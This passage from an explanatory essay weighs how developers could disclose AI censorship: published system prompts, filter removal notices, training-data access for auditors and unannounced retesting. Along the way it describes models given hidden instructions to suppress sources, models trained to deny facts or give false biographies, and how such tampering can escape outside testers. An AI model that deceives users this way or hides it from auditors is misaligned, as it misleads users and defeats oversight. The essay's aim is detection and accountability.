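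The high figure probably overstates how easy it would be to catch a commercial developer. Changing the weights made the stories less fluent and more repetitive, and a developer with more time and skill could avoid these flaws. The low figure is a serious problem for outside testers, because a hidden instruction is also the easiest way to suppress information.

### What developers could disclose

Publishing a model's hidden instructions would close much of that gap. Users discovered Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources because they could read it. But published instructions don't show what a model learned in training, what a separate filter blocks, or which pages its search tool leaves out. Readers also have to trust that the provider publishes the instructions it actually uses and keeps them up to date.

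Removal notices would help users recognize filtering. DeepSeek's service already recorded "content_filter" in data that users didn't see, so a provider could display a message that a filter had stopped an answer, with the rule or legal demand behind it. A public archive like Lumen could collect the demands. Notices work when a system blocks a particular page or reply, but they wouldn't expose a model trained to give a false biography, because nothing is removed when it answers. Governments can also forbid notices, and a vague one shown on every answer would be as uninformative as Google's notice about the right to be forgotten.

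Training examples that teach a model to deny who Liu Xiaobo was would be much stronger evidence of intent than any number of wrong answers. Rager and colleagues could check their search program against Tulu 3 because its developers had published what they trained it to refuse. The researchers say the corresponding data for most models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, remain largely undocumented and closed to outside auditors. Even published training data would not show which facts censors had removed from the web before the developer collected the data, unless auditors compared the collection with independent archives.

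Developers have reasons to keep training data private, including competition and the risk of lawsuits. As a compromise, a few independent auditors could examine the material without publishing all of it. Ashok and colleagues want auditors to have access to the weights so that they can query a model without any hidden instruction. Auditors could then run the internal tests, compare the model with the service people use, and ask the developer to explain the differences. They could still miss a subject nobody thought to test, and their findings would apply only to the versions they examined. A developer can change an instruction the day after the auditors leave, so the auditors would have to repeat the tests on the public service at unannounced times.
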